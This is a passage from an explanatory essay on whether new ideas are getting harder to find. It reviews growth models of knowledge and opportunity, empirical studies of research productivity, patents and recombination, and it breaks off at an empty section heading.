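Growiec and Schumacher propose using patent citations to measure opportunity. A patent that many later patents cite, especially patents in other fields, presumably opened up more work than one that nobody cites. Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg found that a patent receives about 80 percent of its citations within 20 years, which Growiec and Schumacher take as a sign that each innovation opens up a finite amount of opportunity. But a patent is cited only after somebody has used the opportunity it created, so citations could measure past additions to opportunity but not how much remains.

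### How far a market runs opportunity down

When μ = ν, the long-run ratio is constant, but its level depends on how researchers divide their time. Growiec and Schumacher compare a market economy with one run by a planner who maximises people's welfare over time. The table converts the A/B values they report to the opportunity ratio.

| | Market | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| A/B, as published | 22.18 | 2.82 |
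| Opportunity ratio B/A | 0.045 | 0.35 |
| Share of researchers doing incremental work | 99% | 78% |
| Growth of knowledge | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Growth of income per person | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The planner keeps almost eight times as much opportunity per unit of knowledge as the market does. Long-run growth is the same in both economies because it depends only on n and the exponents, so the market's low ratio makes people poorer without slowing that growth. Knowledge grows much faster than income because productivity in this calibration rises only with about the seventh root of A.

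The gap arises because radical innovators do not receive the full value of the opportunity they create. In the model's market, they sell patents on reachable ideas to firms, which charge licence fees when the ideas are used in new products. The price of a patent depends on the profit from these fees. With the licence mark-up in the calibration, the yearly profit is one ninth of the wages of incremental researchers, which leaves little money for radical research.

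The planner also counts the spillover from opportunity: each addition to B makes all incremental research more productive through the term B^μ, but nobody pays the radical innovator for that. A firm that does incremental research uses up opportunity and makes other firms' research harder without compensating them. On the long-run path, the planner's division of researchers depends on the ratio of knowledge to opportunity, while the market's division depends on the relative prices of the two kinds of patent.

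Growiec and Schumacher compare opportunity to savings, because people give up some consumption now to have more later. A higher discount rate, which means caring less about the future, lowers both the savings rate and the opportunity ratio.

The calibration cannot show whether the actual ratio is falling, because setting μ equal to ν makes the ratio constant by assumption. Growiec and Schumacher chose that restriction to keep the model tractable and comparable with Jones's. They fitted most of the other parameters to standard estimates, such as population growth of 1.5 percent and income growth of 1.7 percent. But they had no evidence on δ and γ, the productivity constants of the two kinds of research, and arbitrarily set both to 2. These constants affect the ratio but not the growth rate. Doubling γ alone would roughly double B/A in the market economy.

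The paper's published figures for the planner also don't match its formulas. With the listed parameter values, the formulas give an A/B of about 1.35 and 36 percent of researchers doing incremental work, instead of the published 2.82 and 78 percent. The market still does too little radical research, but the published numbers are not a reliable measure of the shortfall. The 2007 version uses different parameters, including μ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, and its figures do match its formulas. Its planner has 64 percent of researchers doing incremental work and an opportunity ratio of 0.32.

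The market in the calibration also has no publicly funded science. Gersbach and colleagues collected figures for 15 countries for around 2006, and basic research averaged 23 percent of research and development spending. Governments and universities accounted for about three quarters of that basic research. If basic research is a fair stand-in for radical research, real economies are much closer to the published planner's 22 percent than to the market's 1 percent. The comparison is rough because it sets shares of spending beside shares of researchers, and because some basic research leads to no new opportunity.

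### Oscillations around the long-run path

If an economy starts away from its long-run ratio of opportunity to knowledge, the ratio may overshoot that value before settling. Incremental research adds to knowledge and depletes opportunity. The larger stock of knowledge then helps radical research, which restores opportunity and makes incremental research more attractive again. Growiec and Schumacher find that this can make the ratio oscillate when the two kinds of research are similarly productive. If radical research is much more or much less productive than incremental research, the ratio approaches its long-run value without overshooting.

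These oscillations occur under the planner's optimal allocation, so they don't require shocks or mistakes. But in the main example, which uses the 2007 parameters, they would be almost impossible to notice. The published solution implies that a full cycle takes more than 350 years, while the oscillating part of any deviation halves about every nine years, so it practically disappears long before the cycle is complete.

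Permanent cycles appear in that example only when β exceeds about 0.966, a level at which adding researchers causes almost no duplication. The planner then gains a lot from moving researchers between incremental and radical work. An impatient planner first puts many researchers into incremental work to raise consumption soon, and has to move them to radical work when opportunity runs low.

A model with only one stock, knowledge, can produce cycles in innovation, so such cycles would not be good evidence that researchers are using up and renewing opportunity. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, some knowledge becomes obsolete each period, and a larger knowledge stock can make new ideas much harder to find. When the stock is above its long-run path, new ideas may arrive too slowly to replace the obsolete ones. The stock then falls below the path, discovery becomes easier, and the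 stock rises above the path again. The paper treats the parameter values that produce the more complex cycles as a theoretical stress test rather than an empirical calibration.

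## The case that ideas are running down, and the rival explanations

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Bloom and colleagues. To find out whether research had become less productive within individual product lines, they studied computer chips, crops, medicines and individual firms, as well as the whole American economy. In almost every case, research effort had grown much faster than results.

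### How research effort and output compare

Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers, although some of the money went on equipment and materials. They mostly measured output as a percentage growth rate, such as the yearly growth of corn yields.

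Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth, roughly 35 percent a year, as steady from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, counting only part of the spending of conglomerates such as IBM. Effort rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other ways of adding up the spending give declines by factors of 8 to 26.

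| What they studied | Measure of output | Fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | TFP growth | 41-fold | 13 years |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 12-fold | 11 years |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 3.8-fold | 21 years |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved | 5-fold | 20 years |
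| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | 25-fold | 10 years |
| Publicly traded firms, over three decades | Growth in sales | 9-fold | 6 years |

The crop figures in the table cover research on pesticides and herbicides as well as on seeds. Counting only seed research makes the fall in research productivity steeper, at 52-fold for corn. But research productivity rose at between 12 and 22 percent of firms, depending on the sample.

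Bloom and colleagues compared economy-wide TFP growth in each decade with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Research effort by this measure rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by effort, fell 41-fold.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant, because research productivity falls by 5.3 percent a year and so halves in that time. Almeida and colleagues misquote the figure as 18 years. Actual effort grew by only 4.3 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years, and growth in total factor productivity slowed.

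Allowing for duplicated work barely changes how fast research effort has to grow to keep economic growth steady. With λ = 0.75 instead of 1, research productivity halves every 17 years, but doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas, so effort still has to double about every 13 years.

There are a few exceptions to the decline in research productivity. In cotton, productivity rose when research on crop protection was included. For cancer as a whole, it fell only 1.2-fold when measured against all published papers on the disease, but 4.8-fold when measured against clinical trials alone. It had also risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Each cancer trial published in 1985 corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year for each trial published in 2006. Productivity would rise and then fall in this way as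 researchers filled a newly opened field, but one disease is weak evidence for that explanation.

Clancy, who reviewed the debate for the OECD, finds much the same pattern elsewhere. German and Chinese firms also need more and more R&D to achieve the same percentage growth. In science, the share of Nobel Prizes for work published in the previous 20 years has fallen from nearly 90 percent before the 1970s to about half. Recent discoveries may matter less, but a growing queue of older discoveries awaiting a prize would also lower the share. The variety of phrases in the titles of scientific papers, counted in samples of equal size, grew through the twentieth century but has shrunk since 2005.

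The evidence is strong that a given percentage of growth now takes far more research. It doesn't establish that opportunity is running down, because research productivity can fall whether the opportunity ratio rises or falls.

### Whether percentage growth is the right test

The main objection to these figures is that researchers may be adding as much as ever in absolute terms. In a simplified example from Clancy, the same amount of research adds 1.5 bushels per acre to corn yields every year. As yields rise from about 100 bushels to 150, growth slows from 1.5 percent a year to 1 percent. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has fallen by a third, but their critics would say that nothing has got harder.

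The result for chips is very different if progress is measured in absolute rather than percentage gains. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, after 43 years it is about 3 million times as large, and so is the number added each year. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds over 160,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did in 1971.

Measuring growth in absolute rather than percentage terms overturns the most famous case, but most of the others still show a decline. Corn yields roughly doubled, so a 12-fold fall in percentage terms is still about a 6-fold fall in bushels. TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold fall becomes about 13-fold. The medical figures don't change, because they already count drugs approved and years of life saved.

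Bloom and colleagues defend measuring growth in percentages because they are testing Romer's assumption, shared by many later models, that constant research effort sustains constant percentage growth.

Clancy points out that if the effective number of researchers stays constant while salaries rise, total R&D spending rises too. Suppose that, after adjusting for inflation, a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's R&D budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. The effective number of researchers, which is the budget divided by the salary, is 1,000 in both years. If half the budget goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 researchers in both years but has four times as much to spend on everything else they use. It is reasonable to expect those researchers to produce larger absolute gains in 2000.

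This reply works well as a defence of the test of Romer's model, but it does not show how many ideas anyone found.

### Three reasons ideas might get harder to find

*Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares research to picking fruit. Pickers may have to climb higher after stripping the lower branches, or they may need more expensive equipment to reach the tree at all.

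The simplest mechanism is that people take the easy ideas first, which economists call fishing out. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, and the easiest takes one researcher-year to find, the second easiest takes two, and so on up to 100. Researchers who can tell which ideas are easiest will find the first ten in 55 researcher-years, but the last ten will take 955. Fewer ideas remain over time, and each takes more work to find. Olsson's geometry captures only the shrinking supply, because it measures the volume of reachable ideas and not the work needed to find them.

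Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) proposed a different mechanism, which doesn't require researchers to know in advance what is easy. Each attempt is a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible technologies, and a draw is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The nth draw has a 1/n chance of doing so. On average, the first 10 draws produce about 2.9 useful ones, the next 90 produce about 2.3, and the next 900 produce about 2.3 more.

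Records therefore arrive at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing by a constant percentage. Patent counts for most of the twentieth century fit this pattern, and Bloom and colleagues note that these counts were key evidence behind Kortum's model.

How much each record adds depends on how common extremely good technologies are. Suppose the chance of drawing something better than x is proportional to x^(−θ). After N draws, the best technology is typically proportional to N^(1/θ). If A measures that best technology, the result is Jones's idea production function with φ = 1 − θ. Bloom and colleagues' figures would imply a θ of 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips, so by this measure diminishing returns are much weaker in chips than in the economy. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

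In Kortum's model, every draw comes from the same distribution of possible technologies, so research never depletes the pool. But as the best existing technology advances, a smaller share of the pool would improve on it, and research does nothing to raise that share.

The third mechanism is the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. The phrase comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equations), who showed in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing. He took this as a sign that people were studying for longer and specialising more narrowly.

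Later starts alone cannot explain much of the decline. An inventor who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career, whereas research productivity across the economy fell 41-fold. If having more to learn has a large effect, most of it would have to come from narrower expertise, which means that an idea takes more people. The amount researchers must learn also does not always grow. Once Kepler had described planetary orbits as ellipses, astronomers no longer needed to master the older system of circles upon circles.

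If the burden of knowledge is the main cause, plenty of good ideas may still lie just beyond the frontier, but getting people to the frontier has become harder. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Benjamin Jones used a model to link his evidence on age and team size to growth and did not measure the link itself.

### Firms with more knowledge find more

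Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated the idea production function for American firms to test whether earlier discoveries were using up the good ideas. If so, the production of new knowledge should fall as existing knowledge grows, but Klüppel and Knott found that it rises. Almeida and colleagues report their estimates of φ, which measures this effect of existing knowledge, as 1.02 to 1.24, far from the value of about −2 that fits the national figures.

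Klüppel and Knott also found that the highest research productivity of any firm has been rising. This is evidence against the view that good ideas are scarce everywhere, though the leading firm might be working in a younger field than earlier leaders did.

One rival explanation accepts that average research productivity has fallen but looks for the cause inside firms. According to Almeida and colleagues, its proponents suggest that firms may have outsourced too much research to universities and become worse at managing the research they kept. If so, the opportunities are still there, but firms are making poorer use of them. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites Anne Marie Knott's finding that corporate revenue per dollar of R&D fell by 65 percent in 30 years, though revenue depends on much besides the quality of research.

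There are two reasons to be cautious about the estimates. First, they put λ, the exponent on research labour, at −0.1. Taken literally, this means that doubling a firm's researchers would reduce its new knowledge by about 7 percent, which is hard to believe and more than duplicated work could explain. Second, firms with more knowledge usually employ more researchers, so the estimated effect of knowledge may include some of the researchers' contribution.

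The other reason is that firms draw on a shared pool of opportunity. If they were depleting it, research would get harder for every firm in the same years. A firm that knew more than its rivals could still do better, and φ estimated from differences between firms would look high. The depletion would show up as a year-to-year decline common to all firms. Klüppel and Knott find such a decline, even after accounting for knowledge and research labour. Bad management could also cause it, but only if management got worse at many firms at once.

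### More patents without faster growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything that weakens the link between the two will look like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues measure ideas by patents instead. They matched American patents to Census records of private firms with employees, covering 1977 to 2021, then examined separately how R&D relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

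They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They also found that a firm that doubled its R&D obtained about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 40 percent more by the 2010s.

The result depends on which firms are counted. Among publicly traded firms alone, patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But these firms' share of patents has shrunk, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to about 30 percent by the 2010s, so a study confined to either group would miss a growing part of American invention.

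To check whether patents had become more trivial, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended higher than they started. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, based on the 2025 version of the study, reported that firms were producing three times as many breakthroughs per dollar as in 1977, but the 2026 version describes a more uneven path.

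In their third test, which comes closest to the question of depletion, Fort and colleagues examined whether patenting has declined at all firms together, after accounting for each firm's own research. They found a clear long-run decline in only two of the 18 versions they ran. However, one of those two is the most direct version, which relates the number of patents to R&D spending. They say this gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

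Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken over time. But the part of growth that firms' own patents don't explain declined, especially after 2002. One possible reason is that firms now gain less from each other's ideas.

These results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the titles suggest. In the Census data, R&D rose 2.9-fold and patents per dollar of R&D rose 1.5-fold, so firms obtained more than four times as many patents a year. Growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Both findings hold if φ is between 0 and 1 when ideas are measured in patents.

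Patents are also a doubtful measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and patented ideas could be getting easier to find while others get harder. Issues in Science and Technology argues that patents are a poor measure of innovation because they have multiplied while productivity growth has slowed. This follows only if innovation and productivity growth move together, which Fort and colleagues question. The steady relationship between patents and growth within firms is better evidence, and it suggests that patents still contain useful ideas.

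The Asterisk essay attributes the slowdown to markets failing to take up better ideas. In its example, researchers keep breeding better seeds but farmers don't buy them. Yields stagnate, and an economist who looks only at yields concludes that plant breeders have run out of ideas. The essay cites research showing that firms' own productivity has kept growing at its earlier rate, while less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites work attributing most of the loss of competitive pressure to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders.

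On this account, there are as many opportunities as ever, but the economy gets less out of what researchers find. That may explain part of the slowdown of recent decades, but it can't explain the earlier fall in research productivity. The figures in Bloom and colleagues imply a fall of about 5-fold between the 1930s and the 1960s, before the slowdown began. Because a firm's own patents still predict its growth as well as they ever did, the weakness must lie mainly in what happens between firms.

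Rivalry between firms could partly explain stagnant productivity. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) describes a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, which found that the returns to R&D had risen sharply. The study concludes that productivity stagnated anyway because firms' inventions now become obsolete sooner, as competitors overtake them. This would mean that researchers were finding useful ideas more easily, even as existing knowledge lost its value faster.

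### Inventors who work farther apart

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed for a patent on the telephone. The US Patent Office called competing claims to the same invention an interference, and in the nineteenth century it recorded hundreds a year, at times one for every twenty patents issued. Ganguli and colleagues report that the rate has since fallen by more than 98 percent, and they argue that inventors now work on more distinct ideas.

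Ganguli and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar the texts of over 11 million American patents issued between 1836 and 2023 were to one another. By this measure, patents became much less similar over the period, but an older technique based on word frequencies shows an increase in similarity of about the same size. They prefer the language model because it was better at recognising inventions that patent examiners had judged to be identical, and it agreed better with human readers and official classifications. The fall in interferences also supports them, although changes in Patent Office practice might account for some of it.

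Their model places inventors around a circle, whose circumference represents the range of feasible technologies. An inventor pays a fixed cost to reach the frontier and then sells an idea to nearby firms. The farther an idea is from what a firm needs, the more the firm loses in adapting it. When the fixed cost rises, the circle supports fewer inventors, and each sells to a wider range of firms.

In the basic version, quadrupling the fixed cost doubles the distance between inventors, so there are half as many. Because each inventor then has a larger market, each makes an improvement twice as large, which takes four times as much R&D. Total research spending therefore doubles.

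Discoveries enlarge the circle on which firms are located. Each idea is useful only nearby, so on a circle twice as large, it takes twice as much research to give every firm the same improvement. Research productivity would be unchanged if the benefits doubled too, but inventors on a larger circle are farther apart and learn less from each other. Breakthroughs can therefore become more common while aggregate research productivity falls.

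Ganguli and colleagues attribute roughly 40 percent of the long-run decline in research productivity to these effects. That share depends on the structure of their model. It also overlaps with the burden of knowledge, because the growing effort needed to reach the frontier drives inventors apart.

The circle is close to what this literature means by opportunity, and in this model it expands. Inventors cover it more thinly, so research productivity can fall even though there is more to discover than before. A shortage of good ideas would therefore call for a different remedy than inventors spreading out. Crowding inventors together would only add to duplication if good ideas were scarce, but in this model it would let them learn more from each other.

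The model predicts that isolated inventors do more research and produce more valuable inventions. The patent data support this: patents far from others tend to come from larger teams and to add more to the value of the firm that owns them. The trend in average value is less clear. Ganguli and colleagues cite rising patent values, but according to Asterisk, Fort and colleagues used the same source of estimates in the 2025 version of their study and found that the average patent's stock-market value fell. The two cover different periods, which may explain the difference.

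### Observations that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once. But they imply different results for individual projects, inventors and fields, and those differences don't show up in economy-wide averages.

| Main cause of the decline | Expected observation |
|---|---|
| People took the easy ideas first | Each success costs more as a field ages, and young fields do better than old ones |
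| Records become rarer | An attempt costs no more than before, but fewer attempts beat the best existing technology |
| Burden of knowledge | Research productivity recovers where new tools or theories reduce what newcomers must learn |
| Worse management of R&D | Well-run firms keep their research productivity while others in the same field lose it |
| Weaker markets | The gap widens between the best available technology and the technology in general use |
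| Faster obsolescence | Inventions work as well as before but stay profitable for fewer years |
| Inventors spread out | Among fields of the same age, research productivity is lower where inventors are farther apart |

Drug companies have the records to distinguish the first two explanations, since they know what each candidate drug cost to test and how many failed. Rising costs with a steady failure rate would favour the first, and steady costs with more failures would favour the second. Stricter safety rules could raise both costs and failure rates, so the comparison would have to allow for changes in those rules.

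For crops, it is useful to compare yields on experimental plots with yields on ordinary farms. If new seeds keep improving in trials while farm yields lag further behind, the problem is slow adoption of new seeds, as the Asterisk essay supposes. If progress has slowed in the trials too, plant breeders are finding less.

Slow adoption can't be the main reason research productivity fell 18-fold for transistors and 5-fold for drugs. Transistor counts describe chips that manufacturers have managed to make, however widely people use them, and the drug measure counts approvals, which come before doctors can adopt a drug. Both falls suggest that the cause lies in research itself, at least within established fields.

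New fields are harder to assess. Bloom and colleagues say their interpretation could be wrong if all the extra research went into improving existing products, while the research that creates new kinds of product stayed constant in size and remained as productive as ever. In the two-stock model, this would roughly correspond to incremental research absorbing the whole increase in effort. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people looking for new products stays constant as the population grows.

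They also suggest that a decline in basic research might have reduced research productivity, and note that publicly funded research has shrunk as a share of American GDP. If basic research is what brings new ideas within reach, this would be a real shortage of opportunity, but governments could reverse it by funding more basic research. To test either possibility, researchers would have to divide several decades of research spending into work on existing products and work that opened new fields.

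## The case that new ideas open up faster than they are used

Research productivity can fall even while the supply of reachable ideas grows. One reason to expect this growth is that inventors make new ideas by combining old ones, and each new idea gives them another one to combine. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. On this view, the number of possible ideas rises much faster than the number of known ones.

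### How pairs outgrow the capacity to test them

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to crossing existing plant varieties at an agricultural station to breed better ones. If every new idea comes from a pair of old ones, a stock of A known ideas gives A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs. Twenty ideas give 190 pairs and 40 give 780, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

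Most pairs of ideas are worthless, but knowledge can grow explosively even if only a small share is usable. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that explains Weitzman's model, starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 percent of pairs yield a usable new idea. Researchers test every pair, add the usable results to the stock, and test the pairs that the new ideas make possible. Opportunity is the number of usable ideas among the untested pairs.

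| Round | Known ideas | Untested pairs | Usable ideas among them | Opportunity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | 87 |

Researchers use up every available opportunity in each round, yet the next round has more, because a new idea can pair with every idea already known. When people know 100 ideas, a new one opens up about one usable pair, which replaces the pair that produced it. When they know 10,000, a new one opens up about 100 usable pairs.

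Testing takes resources, however. In the essay's example, each test costs $1 million. US output in 2020 was $21 trillion, enough to pay for 21 million tests. Round 6 needs less than a tenth of that number, but round 7 needs about seven times as many. From then on, extra pairs make no difference, and the number of new ideas depends on how many tests people can afford. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to process potential ideas into usable ones. In the two-stock model, this corresponds to setting μ to zero, so that more opportunity no longer helps incremental researchers find more.

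At this stage, knowledge grows by a constant percentage a year if people spend a fixed share of income on testing and income rises in proportion to the number of ideas. The usable share of pairs and the cost of a test must also stay constant. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and can become infinite if they become easier.

The cost of a test could also rise with wages, if tests mostly take up researchers' time. The number of tests then depends on the number of researchers, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, as in Jones's 1995 model.

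### Many recipes, but few excellent ones

In Weitzman's model, a pair is either usable or not. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) lets ideas, which he calls recipes, vary in quality and assumes that people use only the best one for each purpose. A recipe can contain any selection from N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion.

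In Jones's model, as in Kortum's, the productivity of each recipe is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Kortum needed a distribution in which extremely good technologies are fairly common, but Jones uses thin-tailed distributions, such as the normal distribution, in which they are very rare.

The simplest case is the exponential distribution, where the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). After K draws, the best one is typically close to the natural logarithm of K, the value of x at which K × e^(−x) equals 1.

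| Ingredients | Recipes | Typical productivity of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |
| 80 | about 1.2 trillion trillion | 55.5 |

Each doubling of productivity requires vastly more recipes than the last, but doubling the number of ingredients supplies them. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 percent a year, productivity does too. With a normal distribution, productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients in the long run.

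Growth would be much slower if the number of recipes grew only by a constant percentage. If the number doubled every 35 years, each doubling would add 0.69 to the best productivity. Starting from 13.9, the best productivity would rise by 5 percent in the first 35 years and by a smaller percentage in each later 35-year period.

Only some thin-tailed distributions give steady growth. Let η(x) be the percentage by which the chance of exceeding x falls when x rises by 1 percent. Jones proves that growth settles at a constant rate only if η(x) eventually rises in proportion to some power of x. This measure equals x for the exponential distribution and behaves like x² for the normal. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity is normal, excellent recipes are common enough for growth to become explosive. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model life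 expectancy, they are so rare that the growth rate falls towards zero. Nobody can sample undiscovered technologies, so the choice of distribution rests on how common such distributions are elsewhere and on the steady growth it is supposed to explain.

Even with trillions of recipes, long-run growth in this model requires a growing research input, because researchers add ingredients according to the usual idea production function, with N in place of A.

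Jones's model also assumes that searching takes very little research. The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes to evaluate and the 41st adds over a trillion, but evaluating the recipes added by the 41st doesn't take a million times as much research. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* interprets this as a two-stage process in which people sift through the possibilities for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If they had to pay to test every recipe, growth would slow.

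So Weitzman and Jones each get steady growth by leaving out a difficulty that the other includes. In Weitzman's model, testing pairs of ideas takes resources, but the share of pairs that are usable stays constant. In Jones's model, better recipes become extremely rare, but sifting through recipes takes no resources. Growth would slow in an economy with both difficulties.

Counting improvements is one way to test Jones's version against Kortum's. In Kortum's model, a constant number of improvements a year can sustain steady growth because each raises productivity by a sizeable percentage on average. In Jones's model, improvements get smaller in percentage terms, so steady growth needs more of them each year. For example, with the exponential distribution, going from 20 to 40 ingredients produces about 14 record-breaking recipes and going from 40 to 80 produces about 28, although productivity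 doubles both times. Jones reports that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. That supports his version, though people might also be patenting and publishing more for reasons unrelated to the number of good ideas.

### The adjacent possible

In 2000 Stuart Kauffman, who studies complex systems, introduced the term "adjacent possible" to explain how living things create new niches that life then expands into. *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (Taalbi, 2022) applies the term to innovation, where it means the opportunity set, except that any new idea may bring others within reach. Once people had the light bulb, they could invent desk lamps, spotlights and headlights.

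Tria and colleagues represent this process with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour is a kind of idea. Whoever draws a ball returns it with extra copies, which represents people's tendency to reuse what they know. The first time anyone draws a colour, they also add balls in entirely new colours.

Suppose that each draw adds four copies and each new colour adds three unseen colours. Drawing a new colour removes one colour from the unseen ones and adds three, so their number rises by two. In the long run there are about two unseen colours for every colour found, so the opportunity ratio stays at 2. Yet new colours turn up less and less often, because the copies fill the urn. Quadrupling the number of draws only about doubles the number of colours found. This less-than-proportional growth in the number of distinct kinds is called Heaps' law. New kinds of idea can therefore turn up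 less often even when opportunity grows as fast as knowledge.

Kauffman objected that the colours in the urn never combine. A later model, the Theory of the Adjacent Possible (TAP), gives every pair of ideas some chance of producing a new one, every group of three a smaller chance, and so on. Knowledge then grows slowly for a very long time before it explodes. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman argue that such a process made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere, at some time. But income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for the past century, so something must have limited this acceleration.

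Taalbi points out another difficulty. If a firm's opportunities grew more than proportionally with its past innovations, and it could exploit them all, the leading firm would pull further ahead until it produced nearly every innovation, which has not happened.

Nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. Even in hindsight, we could know how large it was at a given date only if people had since found everything in it. Economists have therefore studied the ideas people did find.

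### Evidence from products, patents and drugs

Taalbi used two Swedish engineering trade journals to identify 3,086 innovations that 1,493 organisations launched between 1908 and 2016. The sample includes only products and processes that journalists wrote about and leaves out advertisements. It is therefore better than patents at capturing inventions that reached the market.

Organisations with twice as many past innovations produced about twice as many new ones a year. Among those with few past innovations, twice as many went with nearly three times as many new ones. This fits Weitzman's account, in which the supply of combinations limits research at first and the effort of searching through them limits it later. But the estimates largely compare organisations with one another. A firm with unusually good engineers would have produced more innovations in the past and would keep producing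 more, even if the earlier ones had not made any of the later ones possible.

Doubling an organisation's innovations increased its number of product types by only about 50 percent, as Heaps' law would suggest. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, because Taalbi used a standard industrial classification with a fixed list of product types, and each type can be new to an organisation only once. The new products a firm could reach also depended on what it already made. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, shipbuilders and paper producers had fewer routes into new products than makers of steel or radios.

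*The Innovation Paradox* counts the concepts that go into inventions instead of the inventions themselves. It uses TechNet, a database of over 4 million technical terms from American patents, and treats each term as a concept. The number of concepts grew by about the same amount each year from 1981 to 2016. It should have grown exponentially if concepts multiplied by combining. New concepts per patent fell by about three quarters, from 2.15 to 0.54.

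New concepts also became 31 percent more similar to existing ones, which the study interprets as a loss of originality. "Deep learning", for example, counts as unoriginal because it is close to "neural network". However, the study calculated similarity from all the patents of the period together, so the result partly reflects how people used a term after it first appeared. A concept could look unoriginal because many inventors later connected it to older ones.

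If technical terms are a fair measure of ingredients, the linear growth of concepts is a problem for Jones's explanation, which needs the number of ingredients to grow exponentially. With linear growth, each added ingredient still doubles the number of recipes, but the percentage growth of productivity fades. The fall in new concepts per patent, however, doesn't show that opportunity is running out, because draws of new colours from the urn also become rarer while the number of unseen colours in it rises.

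Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, comes closest to observing ingredients and recipes separately. The ingredients are functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has two of them attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Teng studied 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010. These drugs contained 1,044 different functional groups.

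A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It counts as a recombination if all its groups were known but the firm had never put them together. Over the period, recombinations rose from 68 to 82 percent of new drugs, and novel drugs fell from 20 to 8 percent. The rest repeated the firm's earlier combinations. Firms kept patenting roughly 650 drugs a year.

This is good evidence that recombination can make up for a shortage of new ingredients for at least two decades. It is weaker evidence for lasting growth, because the number of drugs stayed flat and many never reached patients. The database also covers few drugs from before 1985, so some groups that seemed new in 1990 may have been older, which would exaggerate the decline in novelty. Some recombinations were new only to the firm, and counting just those that were new to the whole market lowers the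 average share of recombinations from 79 to 65 percent.

In Teng's growth model, which he fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 percent at first and eventually stops it. The long-run result depends on assuming that new ingredients keep getting harder to find while useful combinations do not run out. New ingredients also appear to be worth more than recombinations. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new functional group had a larger effect on the firm's share price and received more citations from later patents.

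Patents in general show a similar rise in recombination. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, whose work Jones cites, found that the share of American patents with a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to over 75 percent in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

### Whether useless combinations matter

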